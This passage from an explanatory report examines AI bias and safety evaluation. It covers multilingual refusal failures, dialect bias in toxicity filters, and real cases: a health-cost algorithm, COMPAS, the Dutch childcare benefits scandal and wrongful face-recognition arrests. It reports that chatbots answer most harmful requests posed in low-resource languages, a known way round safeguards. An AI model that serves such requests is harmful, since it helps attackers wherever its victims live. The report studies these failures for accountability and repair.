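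A country can take part in such a test without controlling it. Kenya's institute helped analyze the Swahili results in the first exercise, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the institute did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

Gaikwad sees a similar problem once a chatbot is in use. Developers can fix a failure only after they learn of it, and AI incident databases draw mainly on English-language news. If a Hausa speaker follows dangerous advice and no English-language outlet reports it, the developer may never find out, in which case faster repairs would not help.

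### Failing to recognize harm or failing to act on it

When a model answers a dangerous request in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it and still not refused. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to distinguish the two by examining the internals of three models.

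Across 23 languages, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The researchers then used requests in ten high-resource languages to find a direction inside each model that corresponds to how harmful a request is, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race. A request's harmfulness score measures how far it lies along that direction.

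The score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower overall than in high-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 10. In English, harmful requests score about 15 and harmless ones about 3. In Khmer, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 1. The score separates the two kinds of request in both languages, but the model refuses hardly any of the harmful ones in Khmer.

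Other researchers think the recognition itself is weak. Aziz and colleagues cite two earlier papers, one by Wang and others and one by Verma and Bharadwaj, which argue that harmful and harmless requests overlap inside the model because it understands the language poorly. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, question whether models have a common representation of harm at all. They measured how much of the English signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

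share retained = (e · t) / (e · e)

Here e is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, and t is the same difference in the other language. The share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%.

The two sets of results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. A signal at a tenth of its English strength can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones if the scores within each group vary little. Aziz and colleagues also derived their direction from ten languages, so it may capture something that an English-only direction misses. Oppong and colleagues did not examine whether the models refused. The evidence therefore suggests that models do not completely fail to recognize harm, at least in the languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, but their recognition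 may be too weak to trigger a refusal.

How much work a repair takes depends on whether the model already recognizes harmful requests in the language. If it does, a developer may need only a few examples to adjust the point at which the model refuses. Aziz and colleagues built a correction using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. In low-resource languages, it widened the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. If recognition is weak, the model probably needs much more text in the language. Some of the gap between languages may also come from the filters around the model, though the Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear how much.

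### Harmless text that filters block

Safeguards can also block harmless text. Companies use toxicity filters, which score how abusive a text is, to moderate posts, screen chatbots and clean training data. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Google showed that a filter could rate a harmless statement as toxic because it contained a word such as "gay". The filter had learned to treat such words as signs of abuse because they were more common in the abusive comments it was trained on than in comments overall.

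Safeguards make similar errors with dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that filters trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. In 2021, Xu and colleagues found that "detoxifying" a language model to make it less likely to produce abuse harmed its handling of African American English and of text mentioning minority identities more than its handling of other text. The comparison of 19 models showed that recent language models still tend to rate the dialect as more toxic.

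Filters also affect what a model learns. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters that developers can use to choose training text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. In one large collection of web pages, a list of blocked words removed about 37% of the documents that software had identified as African American English, compared with about 8% of all documents. In another collection, the dialect made up 0.007% of documents.

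These figures are rough, because native speakers who checked a sample found no features of the dialect in more than half of the texts the software had picked out. The word list also removed many texts that were offensive, but the texts it left represent the dialect poorly. Among those that did show features of the dialect, the reviewers thought 51% were probably not written by native speakers. Some were corporate advertisements imitating the dialect. A model trained on such a collection has few genuine examples to learn from, which may make it worse at judging what speakers of the dialect mean.

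### Too little protection and too much blocking

One group can suffer from both errors. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages in each of two dialects, and 100 messages in each dialect are abusive.

| | Majority dialect | Minority dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages missed | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 18 of 900 | 90 of 900 |

The filter lets through three times as much abuse for speakers of the minority dialect and blocks five times as many of their harmless messages. A stricter threshold would catch more of the abuse but block even more harmless messages, and a looser one would do the reverse. To reduce both errors, the developer needs a filter that better distinguishes abuse from ordinary speech in that dialect.

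Aziz and colleagues found both errors. In low-resource languages, the models answered 56% of harmful requests and refused about 10% of harmless ones, so weak protection was the bigger problem. A careless fix could make needless refusals the bigger problem instead. When the researchers adapted an existing method for making models refuse more readily, the models also refused many harmless requests, and their refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests differed by only 6.8 points. A test with only harmful requests would have missed this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

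### Danger to people who speak other languages

A weak safeguard in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. If a chatbot helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the victims may live anywhere. The Frontier Model Forum warns that not all people with such aims work in English, yet tests for these dangers are especially concentrated in English.

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, its answer does not always provide real help. The Forum recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other sources. A vague or garbled answer in a low-resource language might add very little. But some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, so an English test can underestimate what a model can reveal.

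Full testing in thousands of languages is impractical, partly because each test needs people who know both the language and the science. The Forum suggests thorough tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends covering more languages when testing against deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, where even a language with few ordinary users can matter.

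## Records from health care, courts and welfare offices

Most of the tests so far used volunteers, invented patients or prompts that researchers wrote. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices hold records of decisions about real people, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and of some of what happened to them afterward. Researchers can use these records to determine who missed out on extra care, or how many people a court's software wrongly marked as likely to reoffend.

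Records also have gaps that laboratory tests don't. If a judge jails 300 of 1,000 defendants, nobody can observe what those 300 would have done if released. A welfare office finds mistakes only in the claims it checks, so a group it checks more often will seem to make more mistakes. Differences in age, income or health can also explain an unequal result.

### A health program that predicted cost

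Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of risk scores for its program and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

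At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia at the same score. These measurements are a useful check because the count includes only diagnosed illnesses, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits.

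The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care in that year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

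To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias was visible only in a comparison of equally ill patients. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so their original 17.7% share of those selected would have suggested that the software favored them.

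A working model would not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, and that information isn't available in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

| What the model predicts | Black share of top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all chronic illness |
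|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. The model became better at finding sick patients, which is what the hospital wanted, though it became worse at finding expensive ones.

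Doctors did little to correct the software's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. The human check at this hospital therefore left most of the bias in place. British officials defended police face matching by pointing to a similar safeguard, trained staff who check its results.

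The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers had the software predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The study does not show how much worse patients fared because they missed a place in the program, because the researchers did not set out to measure how much the program helps.

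### COMPAS and the two meanings of a fair score

The COMPAS reoffending score runs from 1 to 10, and its vendor, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica matched the scores with later court records. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

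| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

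ProPublica concluded that the score was biased because its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe replied that the score was fair because a medium or high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

Both sides were right on their own measures. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by all Black defendants who were not rearrested. Northpointe's measure divides the same 805 by all Black defendants with a medium or high score. The two groups' recorded base rates differed by 12 percentage points, so by the formula given earlier, an imperfect score could have made both measures equal across the groups only if it correctly flagged a different share of reoffenders in each.

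A judge needs the predictive value to interpret a score. The false positive rate matters more to defendants who would not have reoffended, and among them Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This difference in who bears the errors is real, but it does not show that Northpointe built the score badly. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score after it adjusted for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests. COMPAS also uses defendants' answers to a questionnaire, so that gap could come from answers that ProPublica did not adjust for.

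The size of the disparity depended on the threshold, as it did in face matching. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had left out people it could not follow for two years, but kept some who had already been rearrested. This mistake raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rates hardly changed, because they depend only on people who were not rearrested, but the predictive values were too high. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, a medium or high score was right about 52% of the time, not 61%.

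The corrected figures still count arrests, which can reflect unequal policing as well as crime. The data also do not show how many people spent time in jail because a judge relied on a wrong score.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households receive a benefit that helps pay for childcare. From 2012, according to NL Times (2020), the tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled out a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons and demanded back money it had already paid. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that some parents lost their jobs, marriages and homes. The government resigned in January 2021, after promising each family at least €30,000. Early counts found at least 10,000 people wrongly labeled as fraudsters, and Dutch News'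 *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number of wrongly accused parents in the tens of thousands.

*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, attributes most of the blame for the childcare benefits scandal, often cited as a case of a racist algorithm, to laws, budget rules and courts. Parliament had passed laws that erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes, made parents responsible for complicated paperwork, and exposed them to large repayments and fines. Budget rules gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none, because recovered money counted as proceeds. The administrative courts knew what the policy was doing to families and failed to protect them. The inquiry also found that flawed methods of selecting people for checks had made some groups more likely to come under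 suspicion.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the most detailed account of the algorithm. The tax office began using a self-learning model in 2013, trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The model compared new applications with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare center, and gave each a score from 0 to 1. Each month, staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores but could not see why they had scored highly. A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents.

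One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority found it in documents from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013. Foreign parents must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It treated foreign nationality itself as a sign of risk, which the authority ruled discriminatory. The tax office had dropped the indicator before the ruling because retraining showed that it no longer helped predict incorrect applications.

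The model did not use dual nationality as a risk factor, although news reports often say it did. It counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch. Separately, officials looking for organized fraud searched the benefits database for sudden increases in applications from particular nationalities, and in two investigations they requested details of all applicants with a certain nationality. The authority ruled this discriminatory too. Anyone with access to the database can run such a search without a predictive model.

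Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) makes the stronger claim that racial and ethnic discrimination was central to the model's design. The evidence clearly supports the charge of discrimination by nationality, but it is weaker on how central this was, because the tax office's benefits director said that foreign nationality alone could not produce a high score. Other indicators might have correlated with ethnicity, and past checks that focused on foreigners could have biased the training examples. To find out, an auditor would need to know what share of each group's correct applications the model flagged.

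The model also seems to have selected too few people to account for most of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent about 7,200 to staff between 2013 and 2018. The number could be higher, because the tax office also said that staff checked, in principle, every application that scored above 0.8. In the formula for a group's burden, the model raised the number of encounters for non-Dutch parents, the law determined how severe a mistake would be, and officials and courts left the errors uncorrected. Under a more lenient law, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged might have lost only some time and a few weeks' payments.

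This division of blame is uncertain because parts of the record are missing. An employee had deleted the nationality searches and most of their results, citing privacy rules. Nobody had documented how the tax office trained the model before March 2016. In 2017, the tax office told the authority that it did not select parents for extra checks by nationality. The director did not admit until 2019 that this was wrong or incomplete. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

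### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures when it built Smart Check, a model meant to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and was trained on past cases, and an employee checked the applications it flagged. The city tested it for bias by age, country of birth, nationality and other characteristics.

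Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025, with access to several versions of the model and data on its results for real applicants. They reported that the city followed the recommended practices and spent heavily on them. Tests showed that an early version was biased, so the city revised it, but the model was still neither fair nor effective in a pilot with live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project.

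The direction of the bias may have changed after the city adjusted the model. The technology commentator Mark writes in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city responded by giving some past cases more weight in training. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

A correction can fail in this way for several reasons. The people who apply during a pilot may differ from those in the old records, so a weighting that balances errors among past applicants may not balance them among new ones. A short pilot also includes few people from each group, so some of the reversal could be chance. Amsterdam ran its pilot before relying on the model. If it had stopped after the laboratory test, it would have used the revised version without knowing about the remaining bias.

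After the project ended, caseworkers still had to choose which applications to investigate. Whether applicants are better off without it depends on how often caseworkers wrongly suspect people in each group and how many people they investigate.

### Dutch audits of other systems

Other Dutch agencies have since examined their own algorithms. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* covers a model that scored students for the national education agency from 2012 to 2023. The paper uses data on more than 250,000 students to test a tool that searches for unusually treated groups without anyone specifying in advance which groups to compare. The tool detected a known disparity between students with a non-European migration background and other students. Such a tool can help an agency that has no data on ethnicity, but a person still has to judge whether a difference amounts to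 discrimination.

In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported that formulas had been swapped in OXREC, an algorithm that probation officers use to predict reoffending when they advise prosecutors and judges (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, 2026). The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations misjudged the risk as a result. The probation service had used OXREC since 2018 (Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, 2026).

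OXREC does not use race or ethnicity directly, but it does use income and a neighborhood score. The inspectorate thinks these could lead to indirect discrimination, as the government acknowledged in answers to the Dutch House of Representatives (2026). The figure of a quarter covers everyone, so it doesn't show whether the swapped formulas hurt minorities more. The mistake could have raised some people's scores and lowered others'. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security said the probation service had paused OXREC and would resume using it after making all the improvements.

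The tax office is still reviewing its tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) expresses serious concern about whether the office can show an objective justification for the criteria it uses to select people for checks. The office planned to finish testing the riskiest tools by the end of 2026 and to repair any faults afterwards. More than five years after the authority's report on childcare benefits, it was still unclear whether some of these criteria were lawful.

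### Comparison with human decisions

A biased algorithm may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are more biased. Mullainathan, an economist who also worked on the health-cost study, says that different American judges treat similar defendants very differently, and that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers found that it could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

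Records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, but the lenient one releases 90 of every 100 and the strict one releases 80. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, and can hypothetically jail the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest. If the remaining 80 committed fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm made better choices than the strict judge at the same rate of jailing.

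This comparison works only for people whom at least some judges would release. To cut jailing by 41.9%, the algorithm would have to release many people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers must estimate how those people would behave. The estimate will be too optimistic if judges saw signs of risk that are missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. A judge who jails someone with a moderate overall risk may be worried about one particular violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, which weakens the objection. Their result still depends on crime records, which have the same weakness as the COMPAS data.

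The size of any reduction in racial disparity also depends on the measure. Cutting the jailing rates of Black and white defendants by 41.9% each would narrow the difference between the two rates but leave their ratio unchanged.

The strongest reason for caution is that the simulation lets the algorithm decide, whereas in most courts a judge sees its recommendation before deciding. Albright, who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, points out that evidence that algorithms outperform people does not show what happens when people use them. Judges might correct an algorithm's mistakes, or they might follow it for white defendants and overrule it for Black ones. The hospital's doctors barely changed the racial makeup of the health program, so a human decision-maker does not necessarily remove or add bias.

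The health company could remove most of the measured bias by changing one target because its algorithm applied the same rule to every patient. No single change could do that for thousands of doctors with different habits. But the same consistency let the swapped formulas in OXREC distort recommendations across the Dutch probation service for years. Whether an algorithm does better than human judgment therefore depends partly on whether anyone checks the software after its release. A court could test how judges and an algorithm perform together by showing judges the score in a random half of cases, then comparing detention and rearrest rates for each group.

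## Case reports of wrongful arrests and of violence against the Rohingya

A case report can trace a software failure through the people who acted on it and show how badly someone was hurt. Court and hospital records seldom include that detail, though they can show how often software is wrong. Case reports can't give a rate, because cases usually become public only when someone sues or talks to a reporter.

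### From a poor image to a jail cell

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest in August 2024, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents him. The account below comes mainly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), and no court has yet tested its claims.

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. A police officer photographed the surveillance footage with his phone as it played on a computer screen. In the pictures, the man's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigator sent images of the suspect to other agencies, and a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face recognition program. The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features." A similarity score of 93% does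 not mean there is a 93% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, but the restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer. When the investigator phoned Dillon, he said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. License plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The police never asked McDonald's for mobile ordering records, which might have identified the real suspect.

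Another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she said she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. She had been busy that night and had not seen everything the man did. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The warrant application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice, but left out the phone call, the license plate search, the distance and the quality of the image. A judge signed it the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but clearing his record took nearly a year, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

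The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's face recognition system, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that any officer who treats them as proof is solely liable. The amended complaint no longer names the office as a defendant. The office is right that police, not the software, made the arrest, and several ordinary checks could have cleared Dillon. But a rule that results are only leads gives little protection when a sergeant passes one on as a 93% match.

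### Why a lineup can repeat the error

A lineup held after a face search may not be an independent check on the software's match. The software picks out the person in its database who looks most like the culprit. Police then choose the other photographs, called fillers, for their resemblance to that person. If that person is innocent, he will probably still look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, so even an honest witness with a good memory may choose him. The ACLU counts such lineups in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knows of.

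Reviews by police staff can fail too. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes a 2023 case in which Detroit police searched for a woman seen in gas station video after a carjacking. The search returned 73 candidates, and an investigator narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked Woodruff from a lineup that used an eight-year-old photograph of her. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant.

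When the detective saw Woodruff in custody, she immediately realized that Woodruff was the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. The detective could not reach a prosecutor to withdraw the warrant. Woodruff remained in custody until that evening and then went to a hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. A court dismissed the charges nearly three weeks later.

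In Christopher Gatlin's case, a detective steered the victim's identification. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that St. Louis police had run a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. They then showed a lineup to the victim, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first pointed to another man, and chose Gatlin after the detective suggested that he imagine the two men in a stocking cap. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a judge ruled that they could not use the identification.

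### How many cases are known

Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches. In June, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) raised the count to 15 by adding the case of Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom police jailed for nearly three months over a car theft in Florida.

The total depends on which cases one counts. The list leaves out Jason Vernau, a Miami man who spent three days in jail over a fraudulent check. The software had correctly identified him from a bank's video, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. The list also predates the ruling on Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest in Kentucky, described below, and a Florida case that Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reports under the name "Nick". Including all three would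 bring the total to 18. Some of the claims are still disputed, and New York's police department denies making any false arrests because of face matches, according to Biometric Update.

Many cases take years to become public. The table gives some of the dates in the complaint. The times in custody come from the complaint, Yu and Wessler, The Washington Post and, for Angela Lipps, McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

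| Person | Police force behind the arrest | Arrest | Became public | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 10 days |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 | 30 hours |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland forces | June 2021 | April 2026 | 6 months |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 16 months |
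| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | March 2026 | 6 months |

Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, so the count for recent years will probably rise. An increase in known cases doesn't show that the software or the police are getting worse.

Many defendants never learn that a facial recognition match led police to them. Only seven states required disclosure when The Washington Post investigated. The Post identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of arrests. Only 23 departments had records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence, and 15 of those had arrested people without any other evidence. Because these figures count departments, they can't show what share of arrests were wrongful.

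Wrongful arrests can be compared with the total number of searches and arrests, which is partly known for Miami. Police there ran 2,500 facial recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures. The arrests that didn't lead to convictions can't all be counted as mistakes, because prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people and some cases may still have been open. Fewer than 7% of the defendants were told that the software had been used, so an innocent person might have had no reason to suspect it.

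Incident databases inherit these gaps. According to the AI Incident Database, the monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, draws its incidents from news sources. Entry counts are also unreliable because they depend on how editors divide up the news. The AI Incident Database lists the Washington Post investigation as one incident, although some of the arrests covered in that investigation have their own entries.

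### The race of those arrested

As of January 2025, The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests, seven of them of Black people. The ACLU's list of 15 people includes those seven and two other Black people, Trevis Williams of New York and Jalil Richardson, so at least nine of the 15 are Black. By comparison, about 14% of Americans and roughly a quarter of the people US police arrest are Black.

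Several recent plaintiffs don't fit the earlier pattern. Dillon is white, as Biometric Update points out, and so is Kimberlee Williams. Williams was living in Oklahoma when a bank's investigator sent a fraud suspect's picture to an email list, and a recipient ran a face search and replied with her name. She lost her job and spent six months in jail.

The racial makeup of the known cases may differ from that of all wrongful arrests. Suppose one in ten wrongful arrests of Black people becomes public, because civil rights groups are looking for them, but only one in thirty wrongful arrests of other people does. Nine known cases involving Black people and six involving others would then imply 90 and 180 actual cases. If instead the press were less interested in Black victims, the true disparity would be larger than it is among the known cases.

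Even an accurate count would not show that the software caused the disparity. Three of the first seven cases came from Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black. Police also search databases of arrest photographs in which Black people are overrepresented. In laboratory tests, some algorithms produce more false matches for Black faces, so the software plausibly contributed, but those tests don't show by how much.

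### Face recognition and racial disparity in arrests

Some researchers avoid the problem of hidden cases by studying all arrests. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 1,000 American cities and found that the disparity between Black and white arrest rates was larger where police used face recognition. But most arrests involve no face search, and cities that buy the software may already differ from those that don't, for example in how heavily they police Black neighborhoods.

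An overlapping team reached a different result with a stronger design in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). It followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and, in simplified form, estimated

effect = change in cities that adopted the software − change over the same years in cities that had not

This removes any difference between cities that stays constant over time. The study found that violent crime fell after police adopted the software, and that racial disparities in arrests for violent offenses did not grow. The method can still mislead if cities adopted the software at the same time as other reforms. The result also does not cover theft or fraud, the suspected offenses in several of the known wrongful arrests, including those of Robert Williams, Kimberlee Williams and Richardson.

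Neither study separates arrests of innocent people from arrests of guilty ones. If a city wrongly arrested five people a year after face matches, all of them Black, its overall arrest rates would barely change. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether face recognition widens racial disparities in arrests overall, and it can't rule out a disparity in wrongful arrests.

### What courts have ruled

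In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against a detective in the city of Florence. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights.

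Osorio lived in Nebraska. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the software had matched a picture of a check fraud suspect to Osorio's old booking photograph and to another man's Facebook profile. According to the lawsuit, the suspect and Osorio had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the case continue but does not settle the disputed facts, and one district judge's decision does not bind other courts.

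The ruling might not have helped Woodruff. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in August 2025 the judge in her case called the arrest troubling but decided in the detective's favor, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest. The victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup, so the detective had more than a face match. If courts accept such a lineup as corroboration, a rule against uncorroborated matches will not cover more than half of the ACLU's cases.

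Stricter rules in Detroit and Indiana bar arrests based only on a face match followed by a lineup. Detroit accepted its rule in a 2024 settlement that also paid Robert Williams $300,000. Parks also settled for $300,000, and Randal Quran Reid, whom police jailed for nearly a week over crimes in a state he had never visited, settled for $200,000, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

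Gatlin has added a software vendor, Amazon Web Services, to his lawsuit under product liability law, according to ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). Amazon replies that its terms prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations. If Gatlin wins, vendors will have a financial reason to prevent such misuse.

### The violence against the Rohingya

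The most serious case involves a social media platform. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, and the government denies most of them citizenship. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army killed and raped civilians and burned villages across northern Rakhine. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission reported that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

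Hatred of the Rohingya was also spreading on Facebook, which was effectively the internet for most users in Myanmar. Three things could have connected Facebook to the violence: the army's propaganda, the company's failure to remove incitement, and a ranking system that may have shown incitement to more people.

The army planned and carried out the attacks and also used Facebook covertly. In 2018, The New York Times reported that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a propaganda operation that ran pages that appeared to be about celebrities and entertainment. A later UN investigation linked 43 Facebook pages to the military and found more than 10,000 hateful posts on them from the second half of 2017. An army could have run such pages even if Facebook had shown posts in chronological order.

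Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. Many people in Myanmar typed in a nonstandard font, which made it harder for software to detect abuse. Facebook's protection was weakest where the company had invested little, just as chatbot safeguards work less well in low-resource languages. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had been too slow to act.

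The role of the ranking system is harder to establish. Facebook's software predicts how a user will react to each post and puts the highest-scoring posts first. In simplified form,

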